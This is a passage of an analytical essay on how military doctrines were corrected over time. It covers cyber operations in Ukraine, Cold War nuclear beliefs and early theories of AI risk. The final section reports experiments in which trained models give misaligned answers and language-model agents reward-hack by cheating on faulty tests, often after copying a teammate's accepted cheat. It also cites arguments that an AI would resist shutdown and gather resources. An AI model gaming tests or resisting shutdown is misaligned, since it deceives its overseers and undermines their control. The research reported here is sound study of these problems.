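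Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen argued against a more aggressive policy in a paper for the Cato Institute. Their data for 2000 to 2016 showed that attacks neither provoked nor deterred further attacks. From this they argued that a more aggressive policy would raise the risk of escalation without making cyber operations more effective. But a period in which attacks did not provoke others is poor evidence that more attacks would do so. Their claim that few operations achieve much has held up better.

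### Fighting in Ukraine

Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019), in *Invisible Digital Front*, tested whether hacking helped on the battlefield in the Ukrainian conflict that began in 2014. If it did, changes in the fighting should tend to follow bursts of cyber activity. They compared the timing of 1,841 cyber events from 2013 to 2016 with the timing of violence on the ground, and found that the cyber events had little or no effect on the fighting. Shelling and other physical attacks did bring reprisals. Data from the civil war in Syria gave a similar result.

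This is good evidence about the public, disruptive attacks that researchers could count, but weaker evidence about spying. If a gunner used a stolen message to aim, the dataset would include the shelling but probably not the theft.

In the months before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many experts predicted major cyber attacks. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Kostyuk and Gartzke 2022) sorts the forecasts into two groups. Some thought cyber attacks might replace an invasion. Keir Giles of Chatham House, a British research institute, wrote that a destructive cyber onslaught could force Kyiv into concessions, and an American official suggested that Russia might choose a sweeping cyber and disinformation campaign over a traditional invasion. Others expected cyber attacks to accompany an invasion. Healey predicted that an invasion would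 open with them, and two RAND writers warned of a "massive employment" of cyber operations to produce shock and awe.

Healey's forecast was right about the timing, but the attacks fell short of shock and awe. In January hackers defaced 70 Ukrainian websites, and Microsoft found destructive software, WhisperGate, in government computers before it did serious damage. In February an attack interrupted service at Ukraine's largest commercial bank for a few hours. On 24 February, the day of the invasion, hackers disabled a satellite internet service that the Ukrainian military used. In late March another attack cut the traffic of the national provider Ukrtelecom to 13 per cent of its pre-war level, but the company soon recovered.

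Gartzke and Nadiya Kostyuk had expected something like this. In a statistical study of conflicts between rivals from 2000 to 2010, they had found that states mostly used cyber and conventional operations independently. They think hackers are good at stealing information and spreading lies, while armies are good at taking territory, which is what Russia wanted. Combining the two kinds of operation is also hard, because a hacker who has used up one flaw has to find another, while a gunner can keep firing as long as there is ammunition. Russian commanders, who had trouble coordinating even their own ground forces, seem to have expected a short war and planned accordingly.

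Russia also had reasons to leave Ukraine's networks running. Its troops talked over Ukrainian mobile networks and navigated with online maps, and its spies were eavesdropping on Ukraine's networks. If Russia had won, it would have had to rebuild whatever it had broken.

The Department of Defense's *2023 Cyber Strategy* (2023) agrees that Russia's efforts "yielded limited results", but attributes this largely to the resilience of Ukrainian networks and to foreign help. Kostyuk and Gartzke had considered this explanation and thought it unlikely, because the attacks they could see looked hasty and Russia had been inside Ukrainian networks for years without doing much damage. If Ukraine's preparations blunted the attacks, other countries can copy them, but if Russia did not try very hard, the war may not have tested those preparations.

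Later events partly support the Pentagon's side but also show the limits of both accounts. In December 2023 hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off some 24 million customers, many of them for days. Ukraine's security service said the intruders had been inside since at least May. So Russia was willing to destroy a network its own spies might have used, and it could carry out a serious attack with months to prepare. The attack didn't change the front line. By the middle of 2025, the CyberPeace Institute had documented more than 650 pro-Russian attacks and found that none had been decisive on the battlefield, according to Anticoruptie.md's *Cyber Aspects of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict*.

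### Satellites in the war

The attack on the day of the invasion struck the KA-SAT satellite network, which the American company Viasat owned. The hackers got into the network that managed the customers' modems, not the satellite itself, and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory, so that tens of thousands stopped working across Europe. Thousands of German wind turbines lost their remote connection, which the German government called collateral damage. A senior Ukrainian official first spoke of a huge loss in communications, but later said that the army had mainly relied on other lines. The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia in May, about eleven weeks after the attack.

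Two days after the invasion, Ukraine's digital minister asked Elon Musk for access to Starlink, the satellite internet service run by his company SpaceX, and the first terminals arrived within days. Ukrainian units came to rely on it for communications and for flying drones. Russia jammed it with some success but did not shut it down. Starlink already had about 2,000 satellites in low orbit, and a terminal switches from one to the next. Lupton's survivability school had warned against depending on satellites in a major war, which is sensible advice for a country with a few dozen expensive ones. Shooting down thousands one at a time is impractical. A nuclear weapon in orbit could disable many at once, which is partly why it worries American officials.

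A satellite constellation can survive the loss of many satellites and still fail because of one bad update or one person's decision. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In July 2025 a software failure at SpaceX interrupted the service worldwide for about two and a half hours, including along the front. *Securing the Digital and Orbital Frontiers in Ukraine*, from the American research institute CSIS, recommends that any force sent to keep a future peace be able to protect both networks and satellite services.

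### Does the new doctrine work?

In its 2023 strategy, the Pentagon was unusually direct in admitting error, reporting that "cyber capabilities held in reserve or employed in isolation render little deterrent effect". The department says it learned this from experience, most of which is classified. The conclusion is still believable, because it is hard to threaten an opponent with a secret way into its network without revealing it. The strategy keeps deterrence as a goal, but calls for cyber operations to strengthen it alongside diplomacy, sanctions and conventional forces, while Cyber Command continues to disrupt opponents day to day.

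Recent American raids are the best public evidence that cyber operations can help in combat. When American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed Cyber Command among the supporting forces, and Iran's air defences did not appear to fire. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. President Trump said the city's lights had largely gone out because of "a certain expertise" the Americans had.

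In both raids, the attacker chose the date, faced a much weaker opponent and finished within hours. These conditions are nearly ideal for the coordination that Kostyuk and Gartzke thought difficult, and they fit Maschmeyer's argument that haste ruins cyber operations. The evidence consists mostly of officials' remarks, and outsiders cannot separate the effects of hacking from those of stealth aircraft, jamming and bombs.

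Chinese access to American infrastructure is a harder test of defending forward. In February 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had got into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a war. In some cases the hackers had been there for at least five years, nearly as long as Cyber Command had been defending forward. In its strategy, the Pentagon says it expects China to use destructive attacks in the United States to slow a mobilisation. It also acknowledges that the military may defend private companies' networks only in limited circumstances, such as on the president's orders or at a company's invitation.

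This access would score low on any scale of severity because nothing has broken yet. Washington still takes it very seriously, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that capabilities held in reserve deter little. The likely explanation is that the Americans found the access, which made the threat believable but also allowed them to start removing the intruders. Persistent engagement is less useful here than the older doctrine, since the question is what would stop Beijing from using access it already has.

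The White House published a new *Cyber Strategy for America* in March 2026. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Cyber Threats and the New Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), a symposium held that April, compared it with the 2018 and 2023 strategies and discussed the continuing difficulty of identifying who is responsible for an attack. The Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber has said that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain" from a position of strength that deters its adversaries. This aim is closer to nuclear thinking than the one Fischerkeller and Harknett proposed.

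Healey and Jack Snyder, a political scientist also at Columbia, use this shift to argue against the doctrine in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (September 2026). Cyber Command's stated goal is to make cyberspace more secure and stable. Healey and Snyder think more offensive operations might produce stability if both sides sought advantages within limits rather than supremacy. If both want to dominate, each has reason to take risks before giving way, and rules become more valuable but harder to agree on.

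They also doubt that rivals can learn restraint by answering each other's moves, because the rivals disagree about which moves are legitimate. American intelligence agencies concluded that Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he saw the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal as American attacks. The Americans did not think they had attacked anyone, and the interference outraged them.

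Healey and Snyder point out that hostile activity has not obviously fallen in eight years. Commanders tell Congress about dozens of operations, but never report that an adversary has backed down. Healey and Snyder contrast this with the period after the Obama administration made Chinese commercial espionage a central issue between the two governments. In 2015 the two presidents agreed to stop stealing intellectual property, and China's theft fell sharply for a time. But the security company FireEye saw the decline begin in 2014, before the agreement, and some of the apparent decline may reflect better concealment.

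The lack of a decline in attacks doesn't prove that the new approach failed either, since attacks might have risen faster without it. Fischerkeller, Harknett and Goldman defined success as inhibiting an adversary's gains or making gains of one's own, and neither requires fewer attacks. But nobody outside government can measure gains that an adversary did not make. Healey anticipated this problem in 2018, when he asked for criteria and a timetable for judging the policy. He later urged the Biden administration to withdraw the military's delegated authority unless the Pentagon supplied them. Experience can't correct a doctrine if its supporters treat every disappointing year as a reason for more effort.

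The theory's proponents, Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2026), replied in October with *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder*. They welcome criticism as a way to strengthen the theory and stress how widely it has spread, into several countries' national strategies and beyond the military to the FBI. Its popularity shows that officials find it useful, but is not evidence that the operations have made anyone more secure.

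On the available evidence, the doctrine's criticism of deterrence is right for everyday spying and disruption, where threats of punishment did very little. Its promise of stability is unproven, and there is little reason to think it replaces deterrence for attacks meant to cripple a country during a war. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), by Healey and Robert Jervis, argues that cyber operations may relieve pressure in calm periods, but that in an acute crisis, when war looks likely anyway, each side is tempted to use them early. This is a further reason for caution, because nearly all the reassuring data come from calm periods between the major powers.

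### Older data and the flaws of 2026

The data also come from a time when finding a serious software flaw took skilled people weeks or months. In 2026 Anthropic's AI model Mythos began finding serious flaws in large numbers, and Resilient Cyber's *Newsletter #93* reported soon afterwards that more than 99 per cent of these were still unpatched. Clubic's "Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025" (November 2026) put the year's total at over 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4 per cent of flaws, so the number exploited has doubled along with the total.

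The conclusions that are now least safe are those that assume unknown software flaws are scarce. Stuxnet's use of four such flaws was a sign of an unusually rich attacker, but it would be a much weaker sign today. Kostyuk and Gartzke's contrast between the gunner and the hacker also loses some force if an AI system can quickly find the next flaw. Maschmeyer's trade-off may ease for the same reason, although finding a flaw is only part of the work. Stuxnet's designers also needed to know how a particular plant ran.

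Other conclusions should hold up better. Cyberattacks will not occupy a city, however many software flaws attackers find, and an invading army will still want to listen to its enemy's phone calls. Governments will still fear retaliation, but that fear does little to restrain criminals. The main dataset leaves criminals out, and they may benefit most from cheaper attacks.

The absence of catastrophes was never very strong evidence. None of the 433 incidents was above level six, but at the usual 5 per cent level that record is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.7 per cent per incident. At about 21 incidents a year, that upper limit would mean one incident above level six every seven years. If AI made incidents ten times as common without making them any worse, it would mean more than one a year.

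Defenders have the new tools as well, but whether they benefit depends on how fast they can fix flaws. Infosecurity Magazine (November 2026), in "Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes", reports a review of the company's public list that counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Many devices will never be fixed. The Volt Typhoon hackers, for example, hid their traffic behind old office routers whose makers had stopped issuing updates. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, warns that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for everything they have to protect, while an attacker can concentrate it on one part. It also says AI could eventually carry out whole attacks without human help, including in support of an invasion. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*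 reviews the standard arguments for each side's advantage, lists forty-four changes to expect, and finds that no single answer covers them all.

AI executives now forecast a major attack within six to twelve months, most likely one that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, October 2026) calls this the same script that cyber policy has followed for thirty years, in which people treat the seriousness of those worrying as evidence. The record supports Lawson's suspicion of such warnings, but it is much weaker evidence against this one, because the earlier warnings failed when attacks were expensive. Unlike Schwartau's and Panetta's warnings, this forecast has a deadline, so it can be checked by October 2027.

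## Archives and the time corrections took

During the Cold War, American strategists argued about what Soviet leaders believed with very little direct evidence. After the Soviet Union collapsed, retired officers began to talk, some Soviet papers reached Western libraries, and American agencies released more of their own. Historians can now compare what each government believed with what its opponent thought it believed, and estimate how long a mistaken doctrine lasted once someone had good evidence against it.

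### What Moscow believed

*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) traces the American idea of stable deterrence to a 1961 book by Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. The book argued that if both sides could retaliate after an attack, neither would gain by hurrying to strike first. Both should therefore avoid defences that could stop a weakened retaliatory strike, and missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's silos. In the 1970s a group of American critics argued that Soviet leaders had never accepted this, and an official estimate also concluded that the Soviet goal was to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

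Using archives, *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018) found that Soviet leaders had doubted since the mid-1950s that anyone could win a nuclear war. In March 1954 the prime minister, Georgii Malenkov, said publicly that such a war could destroy world civilisation, which contradicted the Marxist teaching that the next great war would finish off capitalism. Within weeks Khrushchev read an article by the physicist Igor Kurchatov that gave the same warning. He telephoned Kurchatov, who told him that the article understated the danger. Khrushchev nevertheless let his allies use the remark to help remove Malenkov in January 1955. After a Soviet hydrogen bomb test that November, the leadership quietly adopted Malenkov's view, and in February 1956 Khrushchev announced a policy of peaceful coexistence.

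For the later period, the main evidence is a set of interviews that BDM, a Pentagon contractor, held with former Soviet officials in the early 1990s. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published them with a commentary in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. By the late 1960s, the Soviet leadership accepted that its nuclear forces were for deterrence. A 1968 Defence Ministry study found that the country could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. One general recalled that Brezhnev trembled when he had to press a button in a 1972 exercise, and asked whether it was definitely an exercise.

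But the officials did not think the balance was stable. Almost all of them said they had expected an American first strike. They saw in satellite photographs that American missile silos stood close together with little protection, and concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for use before an attack arrived. American analysts reasoned similarly about the large Soviet missiles. Soviet planners kept the option of striking first if they saw NATO preparing to attack, at least until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. The American war plan contained the same option.

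The interviews also bear on Kissinger's old assumption that both sides would keep to limits. Soviet officers considered proportionate replies to a small American attack, but they doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited for long. James Schlesinger, a former US defense secretary, told BDM that this doubt made limited American plans a better deterrent, because the Soviets would expect any small strike to lead to a general war. He may have been right, but the same expectation would have made carrying out such a plan extremely dangerous.

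Former officers had reason to describe their own side as defensive. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked their account against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who dealt with the defence industry. In the late 1970s, American officials feared a "window of vulnerability" in the early 1980s, when Soviet missiles could destroy nearly all American missiles in silos. One projection was that by 1988 about 17 of 1,000 would survive an attack. American intelligence thought the new Soviet warheads typically missed by 220 to 280 metres, but Kataev's papers record test results of 350 to 400 metres.

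That difference can more than double the number of missiles that survive an attack. In the standard formula, a silo's chance of surviving one warhead is ½ raised to the power (*R*/*C*)², where *R* is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo and *C* is the radius within which half the warheads land. If two warheads leave a silo a 20 per cent chance of surviving when *C* is 250 metres, the chance when *C* is 375 metres is 0.2 raised to the power (250/375)², or about 49 per cent. By this rough calculation, which assumes that every warhead works, 490 missiles out of 1,000 would survive instead of 200. Podvig calculates that by 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

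American intelligence also overestimated how well the Soviets had protected their own missiles. It expected about 650 of the 1,400 to survive an American strike, but the real figure in 1979 was around 300. Around 1970, after a dispute so bitter that insiders called it the "small civil war", Soviet planners had decided to build forces that could retaliate. They then put far more effort into stronger silos, mobile missiles and warning systems than into accuracy. Podvig attributes the size of the build-up mainly to the momentum of the arms industry. Several BDM interviewees agreed, and said that factories resisted cuts because of the unemployment they would cause. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the interviews, was not convinced. The interviewees also said that Moscow wanted superiority because it feared falling behind.

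American leaders never fully accepted stable mutual deterrence. Gavin (2026) explains in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that the United States had promised to use nuclear weapons to defend West Germany, partly so that West Germany would not build its own. A president who accepted that American cities would always be exposed could not make that promise convincingly. So although Washington signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, it then spent heavily on more accurate missiles. By 1980 the Soviet Union kept about 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, most of them in fixed silos, while the United States kept 24 per cent of its warheads on land-based missiles. In the arms talks that followed, Moscow's position was closer to Schelling and Halperin's than Washington's was.

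### The sanctuary that had weapons

In 2015 a Pentagon official announced that the United States could "no longer view space as a sanctuary". *Space Has Not Been a Sanctuary for Decades* (Dickey, 2020) points out that officials had announced the same thing in 1976 and 1993. Declassified papers also show that the sanctuary policy and weapons programmes ran at the same time.

The Air Force began several programmes to develop anti-satellite weapons in 1958, early in the period when space was supposed to be a sanctuary. That October a senior Pentagon official asked it to stop calling military satellites "weapons systems" because the phrase might encourage diplomatic protests. Under Kennedy, American negotiators tried to define "peaceful" as "not aggressive" instead of "not military", so that it would cover spy satellites. His officials kept the nuclear-armed interceptors as quiet as they could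 because publicity would have damaged the diplomacy.

In November 1972 American intelligence judged that the Soviets could probably attack satellites in low orbit but were highly unlikely to, because both countries needed satellites to verify arms agreements. Four years later, after the Soviets had shown they could reach a satellite within a single orbit, a White House panel rejected sanctuary as "neither enforceable nor verifiable". Dickey found no earlier use of the word "sanctuary" in the official papers. President Ford ordered a non-nuclear anti-satellite weapon in January 1977.

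The United States was better armed against satellites under the sanctuary policy, when it had Program 437, than for many years afterward. Program 437's replacement destroyed a satellite in a 1985 test, but Congress then blocked further tests. The Clinton administration kept the policy that had replaced sanctuary but requested no money for a successor weapon from 1995 to 2000. So neither policy is a good guide to which anti-satellite weapons the country had.

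The 1972 forecast has also held up, as far as anyone knows, because the Soviet Union never destroyed an American satellite. The table below therefore does not list sanctuary as an error.

### From massive retaliation to flexible response

Critics attacked massive retaliation almost at once. Teaching American History's critique from March 1954 lists Canada's foreign minister and the Democratic leader Adlai Stevenson among the doubters, and notes that Eisenhower had said the doctrine was not new. In November, William Kaufmann, then at Princeton, published the most careful objection, *The Requirements of Deterrence*. He argued that an opponent judges a threat by the threatening country's stakes and past behaviour as well as its weapons. Like Kissinger three years later, Kaufmann wanted the United States to be able to respond in proportion to the attack.

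Eisenhower kept the policy for another six years. He had a reasonable argument, since the Soviet Union could not yet be sure of retaliating against American cities. Kugler (1991), in *The Great Strategy Debate*, dates the real change to the 1960s, when the Soviets acquired nuclear forces that the United States could not destroy in a first strike. Kaufmann's logic was right in 1954, but it mattered more in practice as Soviet forces grew.

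The Kennedy administration adopted flexible response in 1961, and Kaufmann advised its Pentagon. The policy's first test was the crisis over West Berlin that summer, when Kennedy responded with a large build-up of conventional forces in Europe. Schelling also sent him a memo arguing that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should choose targets for the message that striking them would send, not for their military value. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, thought this would end with someone seeking the advantages of a first strike, and later called it "a mug's game".

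The war plan that Kennedy inherited had almost no flexibility. It listed 1,043 aiming points, 337 of them outside the Soviet Union. Its sixteen options depended mainly on how much warning there was, and therefore how many forces were ready to launch. Burr and Savranskaya report that the next plan allowed as many as 4,000 courses of action. That later plan shaped American targeting until the mid-1970s.

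NATO did not agree on flexible response until 1967. Many West Germans disliked the doctrine because it seemed to make a long conventional war on their territory more acceptable, and France opposed it until leaving the alliance's military command in 1966. The compromise did not specify when NATO would use nuclear weapons, so each government could interpret it in its own way.

NATO's stated doctrine changed a good deal more than its forces did. Some historians doubt that flexible response changed much. Gavin's *Nuclear Statecraft* (2012) reassessed the policy from declassified papers, and one reviewer in *Roundtable XV 1* concluded that the shift was "almost entirely rhetorical". That goes a little too far, because the build-up of 1961 and the new options in the war plan were real.

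### Fifty years without fire

The atomic bomb started fires in Hiroshima that merged and destroyed more than four square miles of the city. Yet American war planners estimated bomb damage from blast alone for the rest of the century. Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford, set out to explain why in *Whole World on Fire* (2003).

Eden traces the neglect of fire damage to the Second World War. American airmen preferred to aim high explosive at particular factories, so they recruited engineers who knew how blast knocks buildings down. After the war the same community wrote the targeting manuals, which gave every kind of target a number for its resistance to blast. Research money went into improving those numbers. Planners had no such method for fire, so they regarded it as unpredictable, and for that reason nobody developed one.

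The planners could reasonably argue that fire depends on weather and fuel, and that a cautious commander should count only on damage he can be sure of. Eden replies that a large nuclear explosion starts so many fires at once that they create their own winds, which makes the result fairly predictable. The error also grew as bombs became more powerful. The distance at which blast does a given amount of damage increases with the cube root of the explosive power, while on a clear day the distance at which heat starts fires increases nearly with the square root. A bomb twenty times as powerful as Hiroshima's would therefore blast about 7 times the area (20 to the power ⅔) but could set fire to nearly 20 times the area.

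Planners were therefore aiming more warheads than they needed at cities, factories and airfields, though not at missile silos. Other cautious rules added to the excess. For example, the first integrated war plan assigned enough weapons to give targets an average 85 per cent assurance of delivery, although the high command required only 75. By the early 1990s a small group of specialists had built a method for predicting fire damage, and the government nearly adopted it before dropping the work.

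People outside the targeting offices knew about the fires that nuclear weapons would cause. The theory of nuclear winter, which American scientists published in the 1980s, depends on smoke from burning cities. According to Burr and Savranskaya, the Soviet analyst Vitalii Tsygichko said that his colleagues had discussed similar climate effects years earlier.

### Kennedy's crowd of nuclear powers

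In March 1963, when four nations had nuclear weapons, Kennedy said at a press conference that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. By the end of 1975 six countries had tested a bomb, and Israel almost certainly had one. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, counted eight states that had joined the United States in building the bomb. South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons, was a ninth.

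One view is that Kennedy's forecast was simply wrong. Such forecasts counted the countries that could build a bomb and assumed that most would want one, much as the Air Force had counted factory floor space and assumed that the Soviets would fill it with bombers. Canada could have built a bomb in the 1950s but never tried.

The other view is that the warning helped prevent the spread it predicted. Kennedy had said that the spread would happen "unless we are successful", and his government and its successors worked hard to prevent it. They negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, often with Soviet help, promised to defend allies that went without nuclear weapons, and threatened some that sought them. In the 1970s American pressure stopped weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.

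Gavin's account of West Germany is the best evidence for this second view, because the United States accepted a more dangerous nuclear strategy for decades, partly to keep that one ally from building a bomb. If West Germany had gone ahead, other countries would probably have built bombs too, and the Soviets might have gone to war to stop West Germany. Still, there probably would not have been twenty or more nuclear powers by 1975 even without any of these policies, since several capable countries had little interest in the bomb. Judging how much the policy achieved therefore requires more than counting nuclear powers. It requires examining whether each country stopped because of pressure or promises, or for reasons of its own.

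### How long corrections took

The dates below involve judgement, especially about when the evidence became strong. For example, dating the case against massive retaliation from Sputnik in 1957 instead of from Kaufmann's paper shortens the lag by three years.

| Assumption | First strong contrary evidence | Doctrinal change | Correction lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviets will soon have a large lead in missiles | Satellite photographs, August 1960 | US estimate, September 1961 | 1 year |
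| Fallout is a minor effect | Castle Bravo, March 1954 | NATO civil planning, January 1955; US shelter advice, 1958 | 1 to 4 years |
| Socialism would survive a nuclear war and capitalism would not | Kurchatov's article, spring 1954 | Khrushchev's speech, February 1956 | 2 years |
| A bigger bomber force deters, however exposed its bases | RAND briefings, 1953 | Refuelling bases, dispersal and patrols, from 1954 to the late 1950s | 1 to 6 years |
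| Threats of punishment will deter most hostile cyber operations | Incident data, 2012 | Persistent engagement, 2018 | 6 years |
| Bombers can safely patrol with nuclear weapons aboard | Goldsboro, January 1961 | End of armed patrols, 1968 | 7 years |
| Opponents will believe a threat of all-out war over a local attack | Kaufmann's paper, November 1954 | United States, 1961; NATO, 1967 | About 7 and 13 years |
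| A nuclear explosion is a practical way to destroy a satellite | Starfish Prime, July 1962 | Order for a non-nuclear weapon, January 1977 | 14 years |
| Blast alone is an adequate measure of bomb damage | Hiroshima, August 1945 | None by 2003 | Over 57 years |

Officials corrected errors fastest when someone had counted or measured something and the correction was easy to make. Accepting a lower number of Soviet missiles required only a new estimate, and the United States kept building its own. Giving up massive retaliation meant finding money for soldiers and persuading more than a dozen governments. The average lag is probably longer than the table indicates, because the table leaves out errors that nobody has found yet.

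A change that follows evidence may have another cause. Ford, for example, issued his order in response to Soviet tests, not Starfish Prime.

### Why doctrines changed

Joseph Nye argued in a 1987 article on "nuclear learning" that the American and Soviet governments changed partly because their officials came to understand more. He distinguished simple learning, in which a government finds better means to the same ends, from complex learning, in which it revises the ends. The missile estimate and the response to fallout are examples of simple learning. Khrushchev's change of mind is the clearest example of complex learning, because he gave up a belief about the direction of history, though only after he had finished using it against a rival.

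The historian Bruce Kuklick was much more sceptical, arguing in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that the strategists' theories rarely guided policy and mostly helped officials justify what they had already chosen to do. The Reagan administration's use of "strategic stability" fits this well. The phrase was missing from Reagan's proposal for arms talks in November 1981 but became prominent once the nuclear freeze movement had gained strength. His secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told him that a dramatic proposal would "put you on the side of the Angels". *Negotiating Primacy* describes how the administration then called its own accurate missiles stabilising and the Soviet ones destabilising. Kuklick's view fits RAND's work on bomber bases less well, since the analysts recommended shelters that the Air Force did not want.

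Others emphasise budgets and politics. The political scientist Brendan Green went through some 20,000 pages of American documents from 1969 to 1979, and his book is the subject of Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11*. Green found little sign that the armed forces had pushed reluctant civilians into the arms race. Civilian leaders wanted more accurate weapons because they thought an advantage was worth having. Charles Glaser, one of the reviewers, thinks Green underestimates military influence. In *Book Review Roundtable The Revolution that Failed*, Scott Sagan asks for more attention to bureaucracies, and another reviewer asks for more attention to the defence industry.

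The Soviet build-up is strong evidence that industry mattered. NATO's delay in adopting flexible response was largely due to money and alliance politics, and the Air Force ended its armed patrols only after crashes abroad had embarrassed the government. Politics could also speed up a correction, as when Congress pressed for locks on nuclear weapons over the objections of the Joint Chiefs.

Strategists had argued for flexible response in print for six years with little effect on American policy. The United States adopted their doctrine when a new president who had campaigned on it took office and Soviet forces were making the threat of massive retaliation harder to believe. The timing of the change was largely a result of the election.

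None of the three explanations accounts well for the neglect of fire. Officials had the evidence from the first day but did not learn from it. Nobody needed a theory to justify ignoring it. The Air Force did gain larger weapons requirements, but Eden found no plot to inflate them. The people doing the calculations were competent and serious, but they kept refining an answer to a question their predecessors had framed too narrowly.

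## Early theories of AI risk against experiments and deployed systems

Writers worried about machines smarter than people long before anyone could build a machine that held a conversation. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Each machine would design a better successor, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought the first such machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, break into other computers and gather resources, because doing so would help it win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed both arguments in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the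 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did much of the thinking about human values in essays from the 2000s onwards.

Early theorists of AI risk had no capable system to examine, so they reasoned from traits they expected any very intelligent machine to have. Not every writer held all six assumptions below, and Bostrom discussed several possible speeds of progress.

| Assumption | Early source | What depends on it |
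|---|---|---|
| The system is an agent that pursues an explicit goal | Omohundro, Bostrom, Yudkowsky | The main task is to write down the right goal |
| Human values are hard to convey to a machine | Yudkowsky | Plain instructions are dangerous |
| Most goals lead to seeking power and resources | Omohundro, Bostrom | Even a harmless goal needs safeguards |
| Builders will keep the system isolated at first | Yudkowsky, Bostrom | The danger starts when the system gets out |
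| A dangerous system will give little warning | Bostrom | Safety methods have to work the first time |
| Capabilities will rise abruptly | Good, Bostrom, Yudkowsky | Nobody will have time to respond |

### Fixed goals

Early theories of AI risk assumed that a designer writes a goal as a mathematical function and the machine looks for the actions that score highest on it. Developers of today's systems instead train a neural network to predict text, adjust it by rewarding good answers and completed tasks, and then have to find out how the resulting system behaves. Evan Hubinger and colleagues came closer to describing this in 2019, when they argued that training could produce a system with a different goal from the one its trainers had rewarded.

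Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should rule over humans, about 20 per cent of the time. The original model gave none. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code to teach a class, the effect disappeared.

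Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in late 2025 using real training tasks. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on automated tests, known as reward hacking, and trained it on programming tasks where the cheats worked. According to mez-coder's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a summary of the paper, around when the model learned to cheat, its scores rose on every measure of misalignment, including deceptive answers and harmful actions in simulated jobs. Two Claude models that Anthropic had already released scored zero on the same tests.

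An AI system's conduct also depends on what it sees other systems do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with AI agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

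Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw one still cheated. Warnings from an honest agent worked well if they came early. Once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat carried no label.

Vaid reaches the headline total of 20,111 agents by counting an agent again in every round, so the number of separate agents is closer to 12,400. About 80 per cent of the 20,111 came from one OpenAI model. The spread of cheating also depended heavily on the task. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but all 3,055 followed the rule on the second. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where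 it could see an accepted cheat.

Agents seem to have taken the acceptance of a recorded cheat as permission to cheat. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 per cent, even though the cheat was still there to copy. A defender of the older picture could explain some of the copying by saying that the agents' one goal throughout was to pass the check and that the record only showed them how. That would not explain the drop. The agents' behaviour could not be predicted from a goal they carried from one setting to the next.

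### Conveying human values

In his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines you asking a genie to get your mother out of a burning building. You ask only for her to be far away from it, so the genie throws her out. To ask safely, you would have to specify everything you care about, which is far more than anyone can write down. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the same point in a 2017 talk, using the example of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods.

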